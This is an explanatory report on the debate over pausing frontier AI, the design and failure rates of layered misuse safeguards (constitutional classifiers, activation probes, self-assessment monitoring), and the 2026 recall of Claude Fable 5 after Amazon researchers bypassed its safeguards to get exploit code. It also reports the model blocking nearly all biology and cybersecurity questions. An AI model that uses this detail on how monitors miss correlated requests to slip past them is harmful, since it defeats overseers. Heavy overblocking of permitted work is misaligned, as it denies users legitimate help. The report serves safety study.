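Some critics think a pause could make AI more dangerous by causing a larger jump in capabilities when it ends. They made this argument in 2023 against the Future of Life Institute's proposal for a six-month halt to training the largest models. During the halt, chip makers would keep producing chips and researchers would keep finding better methods in small experiments. Once it ended, companies could use all the new chips and methods at once. This unused potential is called an overhang.

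Suppose the computing power available for a training run doubles every year, and better methods also double what developers get out of each unit of it. Effective training resources then grow fourfold a year. Without a pause, companies might build a model with 4 times today's effective resources after one year and another with 16 times after two. If they stop training for two years while both trends continue, their next model could use 16 times today's effective resources without the intermediate model having been built.

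These growth rates are only illustrative, but under them the stronger model arrives after two years with or without the pause. The pause removes the intermediate model, along with anything people would have learned from using it. The overhang argument therefore depends on the value of learning from use, and OpenAI makes this connection when it calls the steady growth of AI's usefulness an advantage for safety.

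Supporters of a pause can reasonably reply that the resources might not keep growing at the same rate, because companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips and can't test their ideas at full scale. A pause could also end in stages, with regulators or companies resuming with the fourfold model and studying it before going further. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in August 2026, when it ran smaller training runs before restarting its largest. The limits Altman and Brockman want, with safeguards before each step, would work the same way if companies kept to them.

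Little evidence has emerged since to settle the overhang argument, because the industry has never paused together and OpenAI's two-week halt was far too short to build up much of an overhang. The argument is still a sound objection to a pause that stops only large training runs and has no plan for restarting them. It is a weaker objection to pacing, which can keep the intermediate models and leave more time between them.

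Kapoor and Narayanan describe a related danger that does not depend on stockpiled chips. They warn that if governments rely on keeping dangerous capabilities scarce and neglect other defences, the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". This danger grows the longer society fails to prepare. A delay is compatible with the remedy, which is to strengthen defences in the meantime.

### The charge of regulatory capture

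David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and chairs the president's council of science advisers, attacked the motives behind the September calls to slow down. Berkowitz reported that Sacks wrote that if the companies waited for the government instead of slowing down on their own, that would prove their campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means an industry gaining control over the rules or regulators that are supposed to restrain it.

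According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, the former czar told the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". He objected to what they wanted from the government, writing that they should stop pretending they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability. In an interview summarised in Wallstreetcn's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, he described the frontier market as a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, and safety as a basic duty that companies should not use as a bargaining chip.

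A slowdown could plausibly help the leading companies. Audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb but a start-up may not be able to, as the columnist Erick Erickson argued in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He says Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the column. The article in EconoTimes adds that expensive standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. A pause could also delay stricter laws, give overstretched companies time to focus on profits, and provide a convenient explanation if their models stopped improving.

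None of this shows that the danger is imaginary, because a company can profit from a warning that is also true. Many of those who want to go furthest, including Hinton and Bengio, don't run frontier companies. Some evidence also counts against a purely commercial motive. Berkowitz reported that Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, noted that Amodei has repeatedly asked for regulations that exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier. Such rules would protect most start-ups, but not one trying to reach the frontier.

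Sacks's alternative, product liability, makes companies pay for harm they have caused, which gives them a reason to prevent it. But that incentive is weakest for the disasters that worry Amodei most, because a company can't pay for losses far larger than its assets, and no payment could reverse some of them. Simply telling rivals to agree is also difficult, because an agreement among competitors to limit what they develop could raise the antitrust questions that Sacks accuses them of inventing.

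Sacks's accusation still serves as a warning about how governments design the rules. Governments can base fees on company size, keep antitrust exemptions narrow and leave liability in place alongside safety requirements. If the leading companies lost interest in a proposal to slow down once it included such terms, he would have better evidence for his suspicion than he has now.

### Karpf's objection to self-regulation

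In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) also distrusts Amodei's plan but does not oppose slowing down. He agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he believes Amodei is sincere. He objects to letting the AI industry set the pace and design its own supervision. He thinks Anthropic will put its commercial ambitions ahead of its good intentions when the two conflict, and he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

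Karpf concentrates on the embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would have lasting, employee-like access to each company. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since some bank supervisors work alongside the staff they oversee. Karpf answers that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines.

Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, many will eventually apply to join the company. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff to be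 a real check on Anthropic and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

Sacks also doubts METR's independence, and The Patriot Post quotes him calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". But the two critics draw nearly opposite conclusions, as Sacks wants the companies to act without an approval regime, while Karpf wants the government to enforce the rules. They partly agree on liability, since Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause.

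Amodei's defenders can reply that voluntary access is available now, whereas a law may take years. The companies also don't propose to rely on voluntary access permanently. Amodei has called for government regulation, and OpenAI has said it is pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to ABC News. These points are a better response to the complaint about timing than to the one about power. The independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave the public information it would not otherwise have had, but OpenAI set many of the investigation's limits. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission can reveal a good deal, but they can't make the company slow down, which Karpf argues requires someone with legal authority over it.

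## How present safeguards work and how often they fail

Both sides of the argument about slowing down cite the uneven record of present safeguards. Experts have bypassed every system that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has examined. But doing so takes anywhere from minutes to many hours, depending on the model and the kind of harm. Safeguards against help with biological and chemical weapons are among the strongest, though one drawback is that they also turn away some harmless users.

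### One request, several layers

If a user asks Claude Fable 5 to help make a virus more dangerous, the first layer of protection is the model's training to refuse. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, this training also teaches the model to distinguish attempts to cause harm from ordinary discussion of a sensitive subject. If the training works, the other layers are not needed.

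Refusal training is unreliable under pressure, even when a model can recognise the harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 study posted on the forum LessWrong, compared how models answered questions with whether they judged those questions harmful. Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. This is a good reason to use a separate system solely to judge whether questions are harmful.

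One classifier examines the user's request, and another examines the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through. The second check matters because a request can look innocent even when the answer is plainly harmful.

When one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a request, the system usually passes it to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so can give a malicious user less help. A harmless user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Some danger remains, because a malicious user can still get whatever help the weaker model would give.

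The last layer, the review of past activity, can expose a harmful project whose requests each looked acceptable. It normally requires the AI company to keep records, which some business customers don't allow. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had begun a public test of a system for these customers. The system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's cloud storage.

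### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's main filters are Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones include explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines. The permitted list is meant to stop the classifier from treating all chemistry as suspect.

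The developers then have a language model without refusal training write many thousands of examples, covering questions in every category along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. Software multiplies the examples by rewording them, translating them and disguising them as known bypasses do, and a further model invents new attacks. The developers add ordinary harmless text and use all of this to train a smaller language model as a classifier.

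In the 2025 design, one classifier read the request and another read only the answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, given the text so far. During training, the developers added up its errors at every position in the text, so it had to learn to recognise harmful answers early. In use, the system stopped the answer as soon as the estimated probability passed a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

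Developers can adapt the method to a new danger by adding a rule, generating fresh examples and retraining. But the examples are limited to what people's rules describe and a model generates, so an attack unlike any of them may get through. The LessWrong study found that specialised safety classifiers on the market sometimes missed nearly all harmful questions, even direct ones, and that simply asking a general-purpose model whether a question was harmful worked much better.

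### What the 2025 study measured

Sharma and colleagues tested two main versions of their system, and the best-known figures belong to different versions.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype built to be as robust as possible, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass. About 183 of them took an active part. They had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer by how much important content it shared with answers from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at roughly 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

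None of the 113 reports attackers submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail the unprotected model gave. Nine answered more than six questions at that level, so the prototype still let a fair amount through. It also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it useless as a product. For a time, a mistake in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

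How much a bypass helps an attacker depends on how many questions it works on. For example, an attacker might need detailed answers for all ten steps of a process and have a 60% chance of getting each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of getting all ten. Sharma and colleagues used a somewhat richer model of this kind and stressed that it was only illustrative. The independence assumption is doubtful because a bypass that works on one step often works on the next.

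The deployable version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of automated bypass attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to less than 5%. They also raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. These are good results, but the attacks were a fixed set, and no human attacker was adapting them to this version. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and it was more noticeable among questions about chemistry.

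In a smaller comparison, Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer contributed by replaying a tenth of the human attackers' requests against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, and 14% still succeeded after refusal training. Adding the request classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the answer classifier cut it to 0.5%. Nearly all of the reduction against these determined attackers therefore came from the classifiers.

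### The 2026 successor

Further testing found weaknesses in the first design. Some arose because the answer classifier was not given the question, so it could miss harmful answers that made sense only when read with the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the question and answer together. Testers found serious bypasses about half as often per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair.

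To reduce computation, the developers put a lightweight filter in front of the one that needs more compute. The first filter checks everything and passes anything suspicious to the second. Because it doesn't refuse requests itself, it can often flag harmless ones without annoying users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager.

In the final version, the low-compute filter is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. While a model writes, each of its layers produces large arrays of numbers. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. This requires almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the numbers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per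 token, compared with roughly 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combined the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The developers ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, recording what it would have blocked without actually blocking anything.

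| System | Computing overhead (earlier system = 100) | Serious bypasses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is the most impressive result. If the earlier overhead was still close to 23.7% of the model's own computing, the new one would be under 1%. Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design to 0.05% in the new one. They contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 study, which makes the fall look larger.

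The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious bypass of the final version, one that answered more than five of the eight forbidden questions with at least half the normal detail. Nobody found one that answered all eight. But a single discovery leaves the rate uncertain. By a standard statistical test, it is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is worse than the measured rate for the older design.

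According to a footnote in the paper, paid testers in the bounty programme found no universal bypass of the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. An unclaimed bounty therefore shows that the people who tried did not succeed in the time they worked on it, which is much weaker than showing that nobody could.

The tests of Fable 5 call for similar caution. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, a public bounty programme of about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours produced no universal bypass but two narrow ones, both on simpler tasks. A separate private programme with 2,000 submissions produced none.

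### Asking the model to assess itself

Besides blocking misuse, safeguards can detect it afterwards, and Anthropic has recently improved this detection. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method the company has used since June. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether it refused the request, whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it, and the reasons for this assessment.

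On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is also an AI system, so these percentages measure agreement between two automated systems. Any misuse that both miss would not lower them.

The method takes little extra computing because the model has just processed the conversation and doesn't need to read it again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the work, puts the extra computing at under 2%. According to the same article, a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate in training. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for assessments that had the right format, the right category of harm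 and a priority close to the one Mythos Preview gave.

Larger models caught far more violations. In a comparison of four sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Detection also held up well for kinds of misuse that the developers had deliberately left out of training, such as fraud. This is one of the few safeguards that seem to improve as models become more capable, which helps the case for continuing to build them.

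However, self-assessment was poor at stopping attacks as they happened, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% when researchers used it as a live filter. According to 凤凰网, live blocking lets attackers see at once which attempt has failed, so they can keep varying it. Anthropic therefore uses the assessments quietly. Each night the system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several serious flags in a day go to the safety team.

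The grouping also helps with false alarms. If 1,000 out of a million conversations are harmful, a method that catches 78% of them finds 780, but a 1% false-positive rate means it also flags nearly 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be real misuse. Staff could not sensibly ban people over a single flag, but they would have better grounds for banning an account that collects serious flags all day.

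In one investigation, the method uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations concerning child abuse from a single business customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The method has found misuse that other safeguards missed. But the size of that case shows how much misuse can build up before a later review catches it. That delay may be tolerable for a long-running fraud, where stopping the offender still protects future victims, but it is much less tolerable when an attacker needs only one good answer.

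### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its experts take to find a universal bypass. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of testing. The institute found universal bypasses in every system it tested, but the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

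Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to bypass safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over the six months. In another comparison, bypassing safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to bypass than closed ones. The long times therefore apply to certain closed models and to a kind of harm that companies have prioritized. They do not show that the same model resists requests for help with fraud equally well.

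More capable models were not necessarily safer. Capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to bypasses, and Davies attributed the gains to engineering work on safeguards. This fits the results on self-assessment. A larger model may be better at recognising misuse, but developers still have to train it to report that misuse and build a system that acts on the report.

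The people who took seven hours were specialists, and testers of this kind may have help that a criminal would lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the company gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close an attempt had come. An outsider without those scores might take much longer, but one who buys or copies a finished technique doesn't need to spend that time.

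These are still the newest comparable figures for expert hours in the institute's list of publications, as of late October 2026. The list also includes a February 2026 notice of an automated method that produces universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. Automation makes expert hours a less useful measure, since a computer can make the attempts while the expert does something else. A measure that also counted computing and the number of accounts an attacker would lose would stay useful for longer.

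### The price of strictness

A company can make almost any classifier catch more misuse by making it stricter, but it will then also block more harmless requests. In a popular product, even a low error rate affects many users. If a system receives 10 million harmless requests a day, an error rate of 0.5% means it wrongly blocks 50,000 of them. At the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured, it would block about 5,000.

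Averages also hide how much the error rate varies by subject. Nearly everyone who asks for a recipe or a poem gets an answer, while people who work in biology or computer security may trigger the safeguards constantly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected results from independent testers of Fable 5. On Artificial Analysis's general index, the model fell back to a weaker one on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

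Anthropic had chosen this by giving Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any earlier model. The text of a request often doesn't show whether it is legitimate. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. One of the middle groups covers work such as testing a company's defences by breaking in. Professionals routinely do this with their clients' permission, but criminals who have no permission may ask for help in the same words. Fable 5 blocks the whole group until Anthropic can better tell who is asking.

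In biology, Anthropic went further and launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training examples and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now usually get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not, so the model remains unsuitable for professional drug research.

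A company can reduce false positives by making its classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or by having it block fewer requests and accepting more risk. The 85% reduction therefore doesn't measure how much the safeguard improved. Anthropic says its new classifier is more accurate, and that its checks showed the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. But it published no rate of missed requests alongside the 85%, so outsiders can't judge how much of the reduction came without added risk.

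Anthropic writes that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. It instead released the model with a crude safeguard, which it refined while people used the model for everything else. A wide safety margin can replace a delay when the danger is concentrated in one field and a filter can block that field. It doesn't help with a model that might cause harm unprompted during ordinary work. Adjusting a safeguard can also make it block more harmless requests, as happened with programming requests after the fix for the bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June.

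### The arithmetic of layers

How much comfort defence in depth offers depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests.

Suppose a system has two filters, either of which can block a request, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the second filter misses a tenth of what the first missed, and 1% of harmful requests get through. If both filters miss the same requests, 10% get through. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% get through. The second filter's miss rate on harmful requests that got past the first is therefore more useful to know than its overall miss rate.

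Few companies publish that number, but the 2025 study gives an idea of it. The answer classifier cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 2% to 0.5%, so it stopped about three-quarters of those that had got past the request classifier. It was a useful second layer, but if it had missed only 10% of attacks, independently of the request classifier, the share would have fallen to 0.2%.

Classifiers are likely to miss some of the same harmful requests, because developers often train several of them on the same examples, from the same rules, using related models. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two classifiers were more strongly correlated than those of a classifier and a probe, even though all of them had learned from similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers. Adding a layer that uses a different kind of evidence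 therefore helps more than adding another similar filter, and reviewing an account's whole history would probably help more than a third check on each message. Persistent attackers will also look for requests that every layer misses, so the miss rate on a random sample of harmful requests understates the danger.

When either of two filters can block a request, their false positives roughly add up, so two filters that each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless requests can together block as much as 1%. A two-stage system avoids this because it blocks a request only if the second stage also flags it. But the first stage uses less compute and is less accurate, and any harmful request it misses never reaches the second. If each stage independently missed 10% of harmful requests, the system would miss 19%. The first stage therefore has to flag even mildly suspicious requests, which it can do because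 the second stage checks them before any are blocked.

### Failures outside the tests

These rates apply only when the safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported Anthropic's disclosure that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Many of the outside vendors that had vetted these people had weak screening.

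The classifiers missed everything in that traffic, however well they had done in tests. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it left its ExploitGym runs outside its monitoring. A list of every route to the model, with a regular check that the safeguards cover each one, would have done much to prevent both mistakes. At both companies the gap was in an internal or semi-internal use of the model, so testers hired to attack the public product would never have found it.

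Evidence about real misuse is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware sellers, and they used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable and Mythos-class models appeared in only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its output.

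This may mean that the stronger safeguards on Fable 5 worked. It may also reflect timing, since the public had the model for only about two of those months. The weaker models had fewer restrictions and were evidently good enough for many criminals. The report covers selected notable cases that Anthropic caught, so it can't show how many Anthropic missed, and no outside body publishes such a count.

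The tests support the claim that, by working hard on one kind of harm, a company can make a universal bypass take much longer to find. Since 2026, it can do so cheaply and without refusing much ordinary traffic. People who want to keep releasing models can cite the 40-fold rise in that time over six months as evidence that safeguards can improve quickly without a halt. People who want to slow down can answer that the experts still found a bypass every time, and that a safeguard that takes an attacker a day to bypass may be adequate for today's models but not for one that could help kill thousands of people. The timings don't settle this disagreement because they measure how long a bypass takes to find, not how much harm someone could do with it. That harm grows as models become more capable, even if finding a bypass takes just as long.

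## The recall of Claude Fable 5 over a safeguard bypass

In June 2026 the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market because of a safeguard bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Anthropic and the officials had no agreed way to judge how dangerous the bypass was, and they reached opposite conclusions.

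### From launch to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected. Government and private testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal bypass. The UK AI Security Institute had made some progress, however, finding a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extending it to longer, multi-step work within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington security think tank.

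Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found their own bypass. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. The government learned of it on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

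At about 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version for trusted partners. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed that afternoon. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

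Talks in Washington stalled the following Tuesday. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return for approved organisations only, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier.

### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its own tests, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than Fable 5. Kimi's weights are public, so recalling Fable 5 could not take this ability away from anyone who had them.

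Several security experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and wrote, "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She thought the researchers had obtained what defenders need from any AI model. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. He also said that nobody could give Fable 5 all of Linux's core code and have it find every security bug, and that Amazon was not claiming to have done so.

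Anthropic gave Moussouris the report, so one party to the dispute chose the reviewer, though that doesn't make her wrong. The letter also drew criticism. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported that the letter had 126 signatures, and cited the security veteran Davi Ottenheimer, who complained that some signatories had earlier described Mythos as a threat and were now playing down its abilities.

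Anthropic's comparison also doesn't show the limit of what the bypass could unlock. Other models can match Amazon's results, but a determined attacker might get further than Amazon did with the same technique. This matters because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, and only safeguards keep the public from using its more dangerous abilities. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, a claim that is more important than the comparison and harder for outsiders to check.

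Anthropic's description of the incident also changed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated 12 June, described a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June, the company also mentioned the exploit code, but still called the whole episode routine defensive work. Yet Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 is supposed to block, so the safeguards arguably missed something they were meant to catch, even if the result was of little use to an attacker.

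### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. It invoked rules against exports for military-intelligence use and did not mention cybersecurity, as Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* pointed out. David Sacks, the former AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the government's action. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that the bypass got past the barrier between the consumer product and Mythos's cyber abilities. He said officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused.

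An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. This partly answers Anthropic's comparison. If officials were worried about how powerful the model was without its safeguards, the harmlessness of the first output to get past them would not reassure them much.

Sources disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company had at first declined to do anything because it saw no real issue. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. Both may be describing the same conversation, in which the administration demanded an immediate fix and Anthropic did not think much needed fixing.

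In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the department, is the body that makes such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both statements are accurate, officials must have had some reason for the order besides the general quality of the safeguards.

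One possible explanation is foreign access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released. Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company's access when the government asked.

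This would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5 at all. Vetted partners were using that model with fewer safeguards by design, so a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was little reason to take Mythos 5 from them. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he referred to "diversion risks" (the risk that a technology ends up with the wrong users), according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The bypass probably triggered the recall without being its only cause, so the episode is weaker evidence than it first seems of how a government would treat a bypass on its own.

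Politics may have contributed to the recall. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the Secretary of Defense celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection.

### Export law as an emergency brake

The government had used the same kind of letter before, mainly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The main legal question is whether a user who gets an answer from a model has received an export, since the model never leaves the company's servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible on its face. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote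 access, because they had not traditionally covered it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the order's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain".

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive, because officials who fear that a bypass could give foreigners cyber abilities should stop access first and settle the technical merits later. That is reasonable in an emergency, but a rule about nationality is a poor fit for a failed safeguard. On its face, the order barred a British hospital's security staff from the model but did not stop an American criminal from using the bypass. It became a full recall only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones.

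Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had himself called for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models. He wanted the government to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks, but he also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write the standards.

### What the halt achieved

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique Amazon described more than 99% of the time, and that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. Within 18 days of the order, the company had trained the classifier and the government had lifted the controls. Supporters of halting releases can fairly say that pressure worked, because Anthropic had dismissed the finding as minor but produced a fix after losing its flagship product while preparing to go public.

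It is less clear that Fable 5 had to be offline in the meantime. Developers can retrain a classifier against a known technique while people keep using the model, and Anthropic did much the same with its biology classifier in August. The 18 days also included negotiations, so they are a poor measure of how long the engineering took.

The fix also did little to protect people. The 99% figure applies to one reported technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks variations on it. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker stopped by the new classifier may get similar help from Opus 4.8. This supports the company's view that the bypass was minor, but it also suggests that the fix did more to satisfy the government than to prevent attacks.

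Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. It lists debugging among the benign cyber activities that its classifiers are not intended to block.

The government gained more from Anthropic's promises. The company agreed to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant bypasses, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls if the company broke its commitments. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) describes this as strong-arming Anthropic into changing its safety protocols. Some of the promises continued existing work, but they apply to future models, which may matter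 more than one additional filter.

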